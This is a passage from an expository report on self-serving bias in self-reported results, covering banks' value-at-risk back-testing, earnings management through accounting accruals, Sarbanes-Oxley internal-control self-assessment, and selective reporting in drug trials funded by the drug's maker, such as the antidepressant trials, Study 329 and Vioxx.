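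The link was strongest in the last quarter of 2008, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. A fall in equity of one standard deviation then went with 4.35 more exceedances, compared with about one at other times. Begley and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the incentive was strongest then, because capital was scarce everywhere and expensive to raise. The weakest banks could also have had the models that worked least well in violent markets, which would produce the same figures. In either case, the estimates were least reliable during a crisis, when supervisors most needed them.

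### The fifth exceedance

The multiplier schedule helps separate the effect of incentives from that of bad models. A fifth exceedance raises required capital by 13% and brings in the supervisor, while a sixth raises it by only another 3%. A bank with few exceedances therefore has a strong reason to keep its VaR high enough to avoid more, and a bank that already expects to be in the yellow zone has less reason to do so.

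Begley and colleagues counted each bank's exceedances over the previous three quarters. Banks with three or fewer could expect to finish the year in the green zone, and those with four to eight in the yellow. In the next quarter, the first group averaged 0.28 exceedances and the second 2.38. Among banks closer to the dividing line, with two to seven exceedances, the averages were 0.50 and 2.48. Begley and colleagues attribute the jump to the incentive, because the quality of a bank's model is unlikely to drop sharply between the third exceedance and the fourth. They found no meaningful jump when they repeated the test at other, artificial dividing lines.

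This comparison is clever, but the yellow group contains only 24 observations, against 392 in the green group. Exceedances also tend to cluster, since a model that has just failed four times may be out of date and about to fail again. The link between low equity and later exceedances was stronger in the yellow group, as the theory predicts, but in the full sample the difference was not quite statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.06). If the interpretation is right, the schedule is partly at fault, because it puts most of the deterrent on a single step.

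### Banks that reported too much risk

The 2002–2006 figures already suggest that banks do not normally under-report their risk. The clearest evidence comes from Canada, where Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, examined 7,354 daily results from the six largest commercial banks. Accurate 99% VaRs would have produced about 74 exceedances, but there were only two. By their estimate, the banks overstated their VaR by between 19% and 79%. Berkowitz and O'Brien had earlier found that six large American banks also made cautious estimates in 1998–2000, although their exceedances clustered after Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998.

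These banks held more capital than the rules required, the opposite of what a simple theory of self-serving bias predicts. The capital add-on is too small to explain this. With the multipliers above, an honest bank with an accurate model faces an average multiplier of about 3.05, so bad luck raises its capital requirement by less than 2%. Overstating VaR by 19% or more to avoid that increase would make no sense.

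Fear of the supervisor is a better explanation. A bank that enters the yellow zone has to defend its model, which takes staff time, and the supervisor may still reject it. Reputation may matter too, because banks publish their exceedances and a run of them looks like poor risk management. A risk manager probably gets more blame for one embarrassing loss than for years of slightly excessive capital. This caution is little burden to a bank with plenty of capital but becomes a serious one when capital runs short, which would reconcile the Canadian evidence with the findings of Begley and colleagues.

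Some of the overstatement may have been accidental. Pérignon and colleagues point to extreme caution, but also to the way banks combined the VaRs of different businesses. Losses on shares and currencies seldom peak on the same day, so a bank's total VaR should be well below the sum of its businesses' VaRs. The banks seem to have allowed too little for this.

A low count of exceedances can also come from a lenient test. Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson (2010), in *The Pernicious Effects of Contaminated Data in Risk Management*, found that many American and international banks back-tested their models against profits that included fees, commissions and intraday trading income, which VaR does not cover. If a bank's VaR is $10 million and its positions lose $11 million on a day when it earns $2 million in fees, it records a loss of $9 million and no exceedance. Frésard and colleagues calculate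 that including such income can let faulty models pass and significantly reduce required capital. The test therefore still depends partly on figures that the bank prepares.

### Changing the model

The best-known case of a convenient new model involved Bruno Iksil, a JPMorgan trader nicknamed the "London Whale". According to a 2013 US Senate report, the bank adopted a new VaR model in January 2012 that roughly halved the reported figure while the position was growing. Begley and colleagues put the eventual loss on the trades at about $6.2 billion. The case shows that a change of method can sharply lower reported risk while real risk is rising, though the timing alone does not prove that anyone chose the model for this effect.

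Ordinary choices of method matter a good deal as well. Merrouche and colleagues, in a working-paper version of their study of 17 banks, estimate the effect of three of them:

- Monte Carlo simulation, which generates many random market scenarios, gave a VaR about 10% higher than other methods, such as replaying past price changes.
- Using more than the required year of price history gave a VaR about 50% higher.
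- Scaling up a one-day VaR gave a 10-day figure about 13% higher than calculating the 10-day figure directly.

Outside volatile periods, losses did not often exceed the estimates even when banks used the methods that gave lower ones, so a bank could save capital this way for years without a penalty. Poorly capitalised banks preferred less conservative methods, except in the third choice, which was how to calculate the 10-day figure. They were less likely to calculate it directly, although that gave the lower estimate.

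In *Banks' Next Top Model*, Sizova (2022) collected the changes that 17 banks reported making to their models between 2002 and 2019. Of 252 revisions, 146 lowered the capital requirement, and only three banks tightened their models more often than they loosened them. For the 11 banks that published amounts from late 2013 on, loosening a model lowered the requirement by over $125 million on average, and tightening one raised it by a little over $50 million. By comparison, the back-test's capital add-on averaged at least $11 million a quarter.

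The preference for looser models is weak evidence of bias on its own. Banks' VaR estimates were too high in most years, so some of the 146 revisions may have made the estimates more accurate. Banks also switched to stricter models more actively in 2007 and 2008, when risk was rising.

It would be more telling if banks avoided tightening models that had just failed. Sizova finds that each extra exceedance in the past year made a bank about 4 percentage points less likely to adopt a stricter model. To test whether the exceedances caused this, the paper uses differences in supervisors' legal powers combined with swings in the American stock market. The result is fragile, because an earlier version with a different sample, Sizova (2021), reported that exceedances made banks slightly more likely to tighten.

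Other results in the later version also point to weak incentives. On average, banks had fewer exceedances in quarters when they revised their models. Among banks already subject to the add-on, though, revisions were associated with about four times as many exceedances. These banks may have been revising their models during a crisis, which would produce the same pattern. The problem was smaller where supervisors had more training.

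### The new trading-book rules

The Basel Committee has since replaced VaR with expected shortfall as the basis for trading capital. Expected shortfall is the average loss on the worst days, so it reflects how large those losses are. Two banks may have the same VaR of $100 million but very different expected shortfalls, because one loses $110 million on a typical bad day and the other loses $500 million.

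Supervisors will still use VaR to approve and back-test the models, as *The Fundamental Review of the Trading Book* explains, and the number of exceedances will still determine the add-on. But the capital charge will be based on expected shortfall, so a bank could estimate its VaR correctly, pass the back-test, and still understate the rarer losses that drive the charge. According to Merrouche and colleagues, expected shortfall is also more sensitive than VaR to the length of price history, which the rules partly let the bank choose. The output floor limits how much a bank can gain from low estimates, since it covers trading risk as well as loans.

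The new rules halve both the basic multiplier, from 3 to 1.5, and the add-on for exceedances. Sizova warns that the smaller add-on may encourage under-reporting. But the largest add-on is still a third of the basic charge, so the penalty for a failed back-test is about as strong as before in proportion to the capital at stake.

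## Accounting estimates and reported earnings

A bank knows its trading profit every evening, but most companies' profit depends partly on things that have not happened yet. A company that sells on credit has to estimate how many customers will never pay. One that has promised its staff pensions has to estimate what the pension fund will earn, and one that owns machinery has to estimate how long the machines will last. Accounting rules allow this discretion because managers know their own business best, and regulators accepted banks' internal models for much the same reason. Only some of the inputs to profit are estimates of risk, but bonuses and share prices depend on profit, so researchers can look for self-serving bias there too.

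An accrual is the part of profit that is not cash received or paid. For example, a hypothetical new company sells goods for $100 million in its first year, collects $80 million of that by the end of the year, and pays $99.2 million in costs. It must estimate how much of the remaining $20 million it will never collect.

| $ million | If 5% goes unpaid | If 3.5% goes unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 100.0 | 100.0 |
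| Costs paid | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Expected bad debts | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Reported profit | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Cash flow | −19.2 | −19.2 |
| Accruals (profit minus cash flow) | 19.0 | 19.3 |

The lower assumption turns a small loss into a small profit, although nothing about the business has changed. An auditor would struggle to call 3.5% unreasonable for a company with no history. If 5% does go unpaid, the company has to deduct the missing $0.3 million from the next year's profit. Accruals of this kind move profit between years, so a manager who uses them to raise profit in one year makes it harder to report a good profit in the next.

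### Bonus plans

Healy (1984), in *The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions*, argued that typical profit-based bonus plans sometimes reward managers for choosing estimates that lower reported profit. In 1980, for example, Standard Oil of California allowed bonuses of up to 2% of the amount by which its income exceeded 6% of its invested capital, with no bonus below that floor. Some companies' plans also had a cap, above which extra profit did not increase the bonus.

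Suppose a bonus plan has a profit floor of $50 million and a cap of $80 million, and the manager can move up to $5 million of profit between this year and next. If profit before any adjustment is $60 million, the manager does best to report $65 million. If it is $40 million, no adjustment can produce a bonus this year, so the manager does best to report $35 million and save the rest for next year, a practice accountants call taking a bath. If it is $90 million, the last $10 million earns no bonus, so the manager does best to report $85 million and save the rest. Close to the floor, the choice depends on what the manager expects next year.

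Healy tested this on the bonus contracts of 94 large American industrial companies, using 1,527 company-years between 1930 and 1980. Accruals were lower on average when the contract gave managers a reason to hold profit back. Under plans with a floor but no cap, accruals averaged −3.7% of assets in years when profit was below the floor and −1.6% in other years. (Accruals are often negative because depreciation reduces profit without using cash.) But the share of years with negative accruals was nearly the same, at 62% below the floor and 64% above it.

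The results were clearer for inventory, where managers have some choice over when to deliver goods and how much factory overhead to include in the value of unsold stock. Across all the plans, inventory accruals raised profit in 80% of the years when managers gained from extra profit, compared with 59% of the years below the floor and 69% of those above the cap.

This comparison has a flaw, which Healy acknowledged. He identified the years below the floor from reported profit, which already includes accruals. If a company honestly writes off spoiled goods, the write-off counts as a negative accrual and may also push profit below the floor, so the two can occur together without manipulation. A further test partly avoids this problem by comparing companies with similar cash flows. In nine of ten such groups, companies above their cap had lower accruals than companies without a cap. The evidence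 that managers take a bath, making bad years look worse, is weaker. In 1995 Holthausen, Larcker and Sloan could not reproduce all of Healy's results, and Gaver, Gaver and Austin found the opposite pattern, with managers smoothing profit.

### The modified Jones model

Healy counted all accruals, including those that no manager chose. Depreciation on a factory is an accrual, and so is the money that customers owe after a busy December. Jones proposed a way to subtract this ordinary part in 1991, and Dechow, Sloan and Sweeney modified it in 1995. The textbook chapter *Earnings management* gives the modified version as:

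Normal accruals = α₁ × (1/A) + α₂ × (ΔREV − ΔREC) + α₃ × PPE

A is the company's total assets a year earlier, ΔREV is the growth in its sales, ΔREC is the growth in what its customers owe, and PPE is the original cost of its property, plant and equipment. All the other amounts are divided by A, so the result is a share of assets. Researchers estimate the three α coefficients by regression, either on the company's own earlier years or, more often today, on a group of similar companies. They then subtract normal accruals from actual accruals, call the remainder discretionary accruals, and treat it as the part managers chose.

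The modification deals with doubtful sales. In 1993 the contact-lens division of Bausch & Lomb sold large quantities to its distributors less than two weeks before the end of the financial year, and some employees gave distributors an unauthorised right to return the lenses. The original model would treat such sales as ordinary growth. The modified model leaves out sales growth that customers have not yet paid for, so the accruals from these sales end up in the remainder.

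For example, a company might have $100 million of assets and $50 million of property and equipment. Its sales grew by $10 million, and the amount customers owed it grew by $4 million. If the regression gives α₁ = 0, α₂ = 0.1 and α₃ = −0.06, normal accruals are 0.1 × 6% − 0.06 × 50%, or −2.4% of assets. If actual accruals are −0.4% of assets, a researcher would record the remaining 2%, or $2 million, as discretionary accruals.

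An honest company could report the same figures, for example because it won a large customer that takes three months to pay. *Idiosyncratic Shocks to Firm Underlying Economics and Abnormal Accruals* (Owens, Wu and Zimmerman, 2017) shows that company-specific shocks are widespread because companies in the same industry follow different strategies. Comparing a company with its industry therefore doesn't remove their effects.

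Fiechter and Wallmeier (2026) explain in *Estimating discretionary accruals in the cross-section of firms* that profitability causes a similar problem. If every company truly earned 10% of its assets, a company with honest accounts that collected only 4% in cash this year would have accruals of 6%, and one that collected 16% would have accruals of −6%. The Jones model does not use this information, so part of the difference in accruals can end up in the remainder and look like manipulation. Similarly, when companies about to sell shares to the public for the first time have large discretionary accruals, they may have inflated their profit to get a better price, or they may simply be unusually profitable.

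Dechow and colleagues tested five models of this kind on several samples, including randomly chosen companies, companies with extreme results, and accounts to which they had added a known amount of manipulation. All five gave too many false alarms among companies with extreme results, which are often the ones researchers suspect. The models also tend to miss manipulation of a plausible size.

The method nevertheless remains popular. Breuer and Schütt, cited by Fiechter and Wallmeier, counted 93 studies of earnings management published in leading journals between 2016 and 2020. Of these, 26 used the modified Jones model, 26 added cash flow to it, and 42 added profitability. In Fiechter and Wallmeier's simulations, the right version depends on how the researcher picked the suspect companies, and the wrong one can give biased results. Researchers therefore have some discretion of their own in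 choosing a version. A high remainder is weak evidence against any single company, and a comparison between groups is convincing only if the groups differ in little besides their incentives.

### Pension returns and loan losses

A single assumption that companies disclose is easier to study than an amount calculated as a remainder. American companies with traditional pension plans deduct the expected return on the pension fund from their pension cost. A higher assumed return therefore raises reported profit immediately, whatever the fund later earns.

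The effect on profit depends on the size of the pension fund. For a company with an operating profit of $100 million and a fund of $2 billion, raising the assumed return by a quarter of a percentage point adds $5 million, or 5%, to profit. With a fund of $200 million, the same change adds only 0.5%. An honest estimate of what shares and bonds will earn shouldn't depend on how much it affects this year's profit.

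Bergstresser, Desai and Rauh (2006), in *Earnings Manipulation and Managerial Investment Decisions*, found that managers chose more aggressive assumptions about pension returns where these had a larger effect on reported profit. Companies also assumed higher returns when profit was close to an important threshold, when they were preparing to buy other companies, and when their managers were exercising stock options. A high share price is more valuable in the last two cases, as NBER's *Pension Assumptions and Earnings Manipulation* (2004) notes.

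Bergstresser and colleagues found that companies with higher assumed returns also held more shares, which return more than bonds on average. Their evidence suggests that companies chose the assumption first, rather than basing it on the shares they already held. Using a statistical method intended to isolate the assumption's effect on investments, they estimate that raising the assumed return by a quarter of a percentage point led to a 5% increase in the fund's allocation to shares. So companies seem to have changed their investments partly to justify an accounting choice, making their pension funds riskier.

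Banks make a comparable choice when they set money aside for loans they expect to go bad. These loan-loss provisions reduce profit in the year the bank makes them. In studies cited in *The cyclicality of loan loss provisions under three different accounting models* (2019), Curcio and Hasan found that euro area banks used provisions to manage profit between 1996 and 2006, and Silva found the same for Brazilian, Portuguese and Spanish banks between 2009 and 2014.

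A bank that wants steady profits can make its provisions too large in a good year and too small in a bad one, so anyone who checked only the good years would conclude that it was cautious. The same bank may also want a low estimate of default risk to reduce its capital requirement.

### The missing small losses

Researchers can also look for clustering around zero profit. *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses* (Burgstahler and Dichev, 1997) examined how many companies reported each level of profit, after dividing profit by the company's stock-market value so that large and small companies were comparable. If nobody manipulates profit, the number of companies should change smoothly from one narrow band of profit to the next. For example, if two bands held 100 and 140 companies, one would expect about 120 in the band between them, and a count of 80 would be suspicious.

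Researchers found unusually few small losses and unusually many small profits in firms' reported earnings. Changes in profit showed the same pattern, with unusually few small falls from the previous year and unusually many small rises. Later studies found this gap just below zero in several other countries, according to Chardonnes et al. (2022).

Durtschi and Easton objected that the gap may come from how the researchers chose companies and divided earnings by market value. *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?* (Burgstahler and Chuk, 2015) sets out this argument and responds to it. Suppose one company earns 10 cents a share and its shares trade at $10, while another loses 10 cents a share and its shares trade at $4. Dividing earnings by share price gives 1% for the first and −2.5% for the second. If investors generally value loss-makers less, this division moves small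 losses away from zero and leaves a gap there, even if every company reports honestly. Leaving out companies with incomplete data could have a similar effect if more of them made small losses.

Tax and one-off costs may also contribute to the gap. Tax draws profits towards zero, while large write-downs push losses further away from it. Researchers who checked whether companies just above zero had boosted their discretionary accruals could not confirm that this was the main cause, but they might have missed it because of weaknesses in the accrual models.

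Burgstahler and Chuk reply that Durtschi and Easton's tests have less statistical power, so their failure to find a significant gap doesn't show that there is none. The gap's change over time is better evidence. In 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened the rules on company accounts and the supervision of auditors. Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson (2015), in *Evidence that the zero-earnings discontinuity has disappeared*, found that the gap at zero vanished soon afterwards and had not returned. If dividing profits by market value had created the gap, the gap should have persisted after 2002, unless the relation between profits and share prices changed at the same time. Gilliam and colleagues conclude that the alternative explanations are not needed to account for either the gap or its disappearance.

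That makes manipulation the most likely explanation for much of the earlier gap, and suggests that stricter rules and closer scrutiny can reduce it. It is less clear which part of the response worked, because the scandals also made investors and auditors more suspicious. Managers may also still be aiming for targets, since they can reach them by changing the business instead of the accounts, for example by postponing research or repairs. In a survey of finance executives published by Graham and colleagues in 2005, roughly 80% said they would consider taking action to deliver a profit figure, as long as it was within the accounting rules and the real sacrifice was not too large. Those answers concern what executives would consider, not what they had done, but executives had little reason to exaggerate.

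### Management's verdict on its own controls

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also created the closest parallel in accounting to a safety self-assessment. Section 404 requires the managers of American public companies to judge every year whether their own internal controls work. These controls are the checks that should stop errors and fraud from reaching the accounts, such as having a second person approve large payments.

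Managers may not call their company's financial reporting controls effective if they know of even one material weakness in them. The auditing standard in force in 2004, quoted by Ge and McVay (2005), defined a material weakness as a deficiency that left "more than a remote likelihood" of a material error getting through, which leaves plenty of room for judgment. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on the controls. Companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares are exempt from this requirement, as are many with low revenue and, for up to five years, many newly listed ones. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, describes these rules in its report *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025).

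When a company reports no weakness in its internal controls, outsiders usually cannot tell whether it has one. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, avoided this problem by studying companies that later had to correct their accounts and whose errors could be traced to weak controls. All of these companies had a weakness at the time, but only 32.4% had reported it. The others had declared their controls effective, and their auditors had agreed. The proportion that reported a weakness fell over the years of the study.

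Some of these companies probably didn't know about the weakness. Companies were more likely to report one when their auditors had done more work, or when they had recently changed their auditor or management, which suggests that many weaknesses go unnoticed until somebody looks harder. Incentives also seem to have mattered. Rice and Weber found that companies were less likely to report their weaknesses if they needed outside capital or if they paid their auditors more for non-audit services. The finding about capital resembles the pattern among banks, where those shortest of capital tended to produce the lowest risk estimates.

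The study behind the 32.4% figure includes only companies whose weak controls led to errors that somebody later found, so the figure does not apply to all companies with weak controls. Hindsight may also make weaknesses look more obvious than they were. A company that has had to correct its accounts can hardly keep claiming that its controls worked. GAO found that management cited ineffective controls in 93 of a sample of 100 corrections from 2022 and 2023.

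More recent research gives similar figures. A 2023 study cited by GAO examined companies that had corrected their accounts. At 34% of them, auditors had warned of ineffective controls while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. The other 66% received a favourable opinion, which the auditors revised after the problem became public. In a 2017 study of 127 frauds, also cited by GAO, auditors had reported a material weakness beforehand in 28% of cases. Reported weaknesses still helped predict which companies would turn out to have committed fraud within three years.

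An auditor's check therefore misses most of these weaknesses, but companies may report even fewer without one. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated that small companies exempt from the check saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. They also estimated that exempt companies that wrongly reported effective controls lost $719 million in operating performance because they failed to fix their problems, and that the misreporting delayed a $935 million fall in their market value.

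The $935 million is largely a transfer, because investors who overpaid for the shares lost what the sellers gained, so it would be wrong to add it to the lost performance and compare the total with the savings in fees. The lost performance alone is still nearly twice those savings, but it is harder to measure, because the researchers had to estimate which companies had misreported and how they would have performed with better controls.

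Other evidence is more favourable to self-assessment without an auditor. *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* compared companies with stock-market values below $150 million. When the smallest first had to assess their own controls, their likelihood of a material misstatement fell more than at slightly larger companies. Their discretionary accruals also fell more, although this measure has the problems described above. The duty to look for weaknesses may have led managers to fix some, even where no auditor checked their assessment.

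Figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator, do not clearly support either view. Between 2014 and 2016, an average of 2.5% of the smallest companies, which were exempt from the auditor's check, had to make a material correction to their accounts each year. The rate was 2.7% among medium-sized companies that had the check and 4.0% among newly listed companies that did not. Newly listed companies are mostly young, which could explain their higher rate. The figures also include only errors that were found, and an auditor's check may uncover more of them.

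Honest reporting may have made companies more likely to face a penalty. Rice, Weber and Wu studied 659 companies that corrected their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010, of which 134 had reported a material weakness beforehand (Global Compliance News, 2015). Those 134 were more likely to face penalties than the rest. The American Accounting Association reports that this remained true when the researchers looked only at cases with evidence of intentional misstatement.

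The researchers suggest that a company that has disclosed a weakness finds it hard to claim later that it knew of no problem. The companies that gave warnings may also have had worse problems, which would itself make penalties more likely. But a manager who expects disclosure to make penalties more likely has good reason not to look too hard for weaknesses. In the reporting model from the first section, that expectation raises k, the loss from being candid, while L, the penalty for a gap between the truth and the report, remains small.

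## Drug trials run by the drug's maker

A company that wants to sell a new drug has to show in experiments on patients that the drug works and that its harms are acceptable. In the United States, the company submits its results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether the drug can be sold. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) cites estimates that industry pays for 70% of clinical trials and that a late-stage trial costs $35 million on average. Most of the evidence about a drug therefore comes from firms with a financial interest in the result.

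The FDA receives each trial's plan in advance and the raw data afterwards, but doctors mostly read articles in medical journals. Researchers can therefore compare two reports of the same trial, which is rarely possible with bank models or company accounts.

### What the maker decides

In a randomised trial, chance determines whether each patient gets the drug, a placebo or a rival drug. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know which treatment each patient is getting. These safeguards stop the maker from giving its drug to the healthiest patients. But a maker that sponsors a trial can still influence it at every stage, from the framing of the question to the "spin" in the conclusions, according to researchers cited in Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017).

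A company that tests its own drug chooses what to compare it with, and almost any drug looks good beside a weak rival. The choice of doses and patients matters too. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, ran a trial of the herbal remedy St John's wort and reported in 2001 that it did not work for major depression. The report criticised earlier, more favourable research for giving patients on standard antidepressants too low a dose. Critics replied that the trial's patients were seriously depressed, and that even the herb's advocates did not expect it to help such people.

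The maker can also choose which period to report. One journal article on the painkiller celecoxib reported fewer stomach ulcers after six months of treatment. *Reporting bias in medical research* notes that the researchers already had results for the full 12 months, which showed no advantage for celecoxib over the other drugs.

The maker has even more room for judgment when it reports harms. An adverse event is anything harmful that happens to a patient during or after treatment, whether or not the drug caused it. The maker has to sort doctors' notes on these events into categories, decide how long after the last dose to keep counting them, and then decide what to publish.

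### Sponsored trials and favourable results

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers on sponsorship. It was published by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Studies sponsored by industry were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, we would expect about 64 of 100 sponsored studies to find the same. Sponsored studies' conclusions also agreed less often with their own results.

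The review's evidence on harms is much weaker. Only four papers compared how favourable the results on harms were, and the ratio was 1.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.64 to 2.93. That interval is consistent with sponsored studies presenting harms far more favourably than others, or somewhat less favourably.

One possible innocent explanation for the efficacy results is that companies run better trials, since a large, careful trial is more likely to detect a real benefit. The sponsored studies were better blinded than the others and about equally good on the other standard measures of quality. But better blinding should, if anything, make results less favourable, because people who know they are getting a new drug tend to expect an improvement.

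Companies may also pick promising drugs to test. If they pay for trials only when they expect success, their results will be better than average even without bias. The Cochrane comparison cannot rule this out, and neither can the newer figures in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, where results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding.

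Industry-funded studies do not always report larger effects. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that animal studies of statins, a class of heart drugs, reported larger benefits when they had no industry funding. Even so, 18 of 19 industry-funded studies drew favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of the 28 without industry funding.

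### What the FDA saw and what doctors read

Company-run trials may look better because companies test more promising drugs. Comparing two reports of the same trial rules out this explanation, because the drug, the patients and the data are identical. Turner, Matthews and colleagues made this comparison for 12 antidepressants that the FDA approved between 1987 and 2004, in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008).

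If a company intends to use a trial in an FDA application, it must register the trial with the agency and state in advance how it will measure success. It cannot later hide the trial from the FDA, or switch to a measure with better results without the agency knowing. Turner and colleagues took the FDA's judgments of 74 trials and looked for a journal article on each one.

| FDA's judgment | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA's judgment | Not published |
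|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

A doctor who read every published article would have concluded that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the figure in the FDA's files was 51%. In each of the 11 articles that conflicted with the FDA's judgment, the main result named in the trial's plan was not statistically significant. Nine of the articles left that result out, and the other two gave more prominence to something else.

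The drugs did work better than placebo on average, but by less than the journals reported. The effect size, which is the difference between drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores, was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files. The journals therefore overstated it by 32%. If the standard deviation is 8 points on the usual depression scale, the drugs beat placebo by about 3.3 points in the journals and 2.5 in the FDA's files.

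Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the unfavourable trials or journals had rejected them. Editors' preference for positive results might explain why the 22 questionable and negative trials were never published. It is less likely to explain the 11 misleading articles, because the authors chose which result to put first.

### The same drugs under different sponsors

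Between 1993 and the late 2000s, Wyeth paid for 14 trials that compared its antidepressant Effexor with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them. Three trials of the same drugs had other funding, and Effexor did better in only one of them. Oostrom looked for this pattern across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, comparing only trials that tested the same pair of drugs.

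The antidepressant paroxetine is an example of how the method works. In trials where paroxetine's maker was involved, 47% of patients on the drug and 31% of those on placebo improved substantially, a gap of 16 percentage points. In trials without the maker, the figures were 25% and 23%, a gap of 2 points. The sponsorship effect is the difference between the two gaps, or 14 points. Comparing gaps, rather than only the drug's results, allows for the possibility that the sponsored trials enrolled patients who were more likely to recover anyway.

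Across all the drug pairs, a drug's reported advantage was 49% larger when its maker was involved. The maker's drug was also 28 percentage points more likely to come out best in the trial, from a base of 39%. The effect was clear for antidepressants, but there were too few trials of antipsychotics to establish it separately for those drugs.

Oostrom confirms that companies fund trials of more effective drugs and choose weaker comparators. Both practices would exaggerate the effect of sponsorship in a simple comparison, but neither can explain a difference between trials of the same two treatments. Early testing, when a lucky result may have helped a drug win approval, can't explain most of that difference either, because the effect shrank by only about 15% when Oostrom used only trials from after approval. Controlling for the number of patients, dose, trial length and severity of illness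 also made little difference to the estimate.

Nobody assigned sponsors to trials at random, so an unmeasured difference, such as how closely doctors monitored their patients, could explain part of the effect. But most of the effect seems to arise after the trial ends. Among sponsored drugs, good results were much more likely than poor ones to appear in a journal. This link was weak for drugs without a sponsor in the trial, so a preference for good results among journal editors is less likely to be the explanation.

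Adding the 77 unpublished trials that Oostrom could find reduced the sponsorship effect by 20%. Many more are probably missing. If companies actually ran four trials for every one in the sample, the effect would fall by about 90%. This estimate is very uncertain and assumes that the missing trials resemble the 77.

There is also some evidence against cruder manipulation. In *P-hacking in Clinical Trials and How Incentives Shape the Distribution of Results*, Adda, Decker and Ottaviani examined results reported to ClinicalTrials.gov, the public American registry, and found no cluster just past the usual threshold for statistical significance. So the individual results may be mostly genuine, even though the published selection is biased.

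### Missing adverse events

Golder, Loke and colleagues (2016), in *Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies*, reviewed 28 studies that compared published with unpublished information on harms. Sixteen of these compared published and unpublished versions of the same trials. In these matched comparisons, a median of 46% of the published versions contained information on adverse events, compared with 95% of the unpublished ones. Someone who relied on the published versions would have missed a median of 64% of the adverse events, with a range of 43% to 100%.

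Some of these omissions are probably due to lack of space, since a journal article may have ten pages and a company's full report thousands. Golder and colleagues found 20 analyses that estimated a treatment's risk both with and without unpublished data. Adding the data made most of the estimates more precise, but seldom changed their direction or statistical significance much. Golder and colleagues acknowledge that even this evidence may be biased, because investigators who find a large gap between published and unpublished data may be more likely to publish it.

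A count of missing events cannot show whether the company put the events it reported into the right categories. To check that, researchers need the forms that doctors filled in for each patient. Researchers obtained some of these forms for Study 329, a trial of paroxetine in 275 depressed adolescents that SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), ran in the 1990s. The 2001 journal article, written largely by a ghostwriter, described the drug as safe and effective for adolescents.

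*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the trial according to its original plan, which treated a difference of 4 points on the depression scale as large enough to matter to patients. Scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and by 9.1 on placebo, a difference of 1.6 that could easily be chance. The only significant results in the company's report and the article came from four outcomes that were not in the plan. The company said it had added them about two months before anyone learned which patients had received which treatment. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked for a document from the time that confirmed this, but never received one.

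The company's report tested 28 outcomes. A drug that does nothing has about a 51% chance of looking significantly better than placebo on at least one of 28 independent outcomes. Real outcomes overlap, so the true chance is lower, but a few favourable results out of 28 are still weak evidence.

The plan for the paroxetine trial did not name a coding dictionary, which tells staff how to categorise doctors' descriptions of events, so the company's staff had discretion over what to call them. According to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*, the new team had the original forms for 34% of the patients and thought that some events the company had listed under unstable mood belonged under suicidality. Readers of the company's tables would have seen these events as a vague and fairly mild side effect. The team concluded that suicidal thoughts and behaviour had increased on the drug.

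Recoding also requires judgment, and the new team was not neutral. Le Noury and colleagues disclosed that one member had been an expert witness against GSK and that lawyers in a case over Study 329 had paid another. They published their data so that others could check it. GSK maintained that the 2001 article reflected the "honestly-held views" of its authors, which may be true. Staff who expect a drug to be safe may read an ambiguous note about a patient's mood as harmless, which would be self-serving bias without any intent to deceive.

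### Vioxx

Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) in the United States in 1999. It hoped to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach than naproxen, an older drug, and compared the two in VIGOR, a trial of about 8,000 arthritis patients. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in November 2000.

The article's figures for heart attacks in VIGOR were based on 17 among patients on Vioxx and four among those on naproxen. Five years later, *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) reported in the same journal that three more patients on Vioxx had had heart attacks. Including them raised the risk on Vioxx from 4.25 to 5 times the risk on naproxen.

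Leaving out three heart attacks made a fairly small difference to the total, but it affected which patients seemed to be in danger. The article suggested that the difference in risk was mostly confined to patients who already needed aspirin to protect their hearts. All three missing heart attacks were among the other patients. Including them raised that group's count on Vioxx from 9 to 12, compared with 4 on naproxen.

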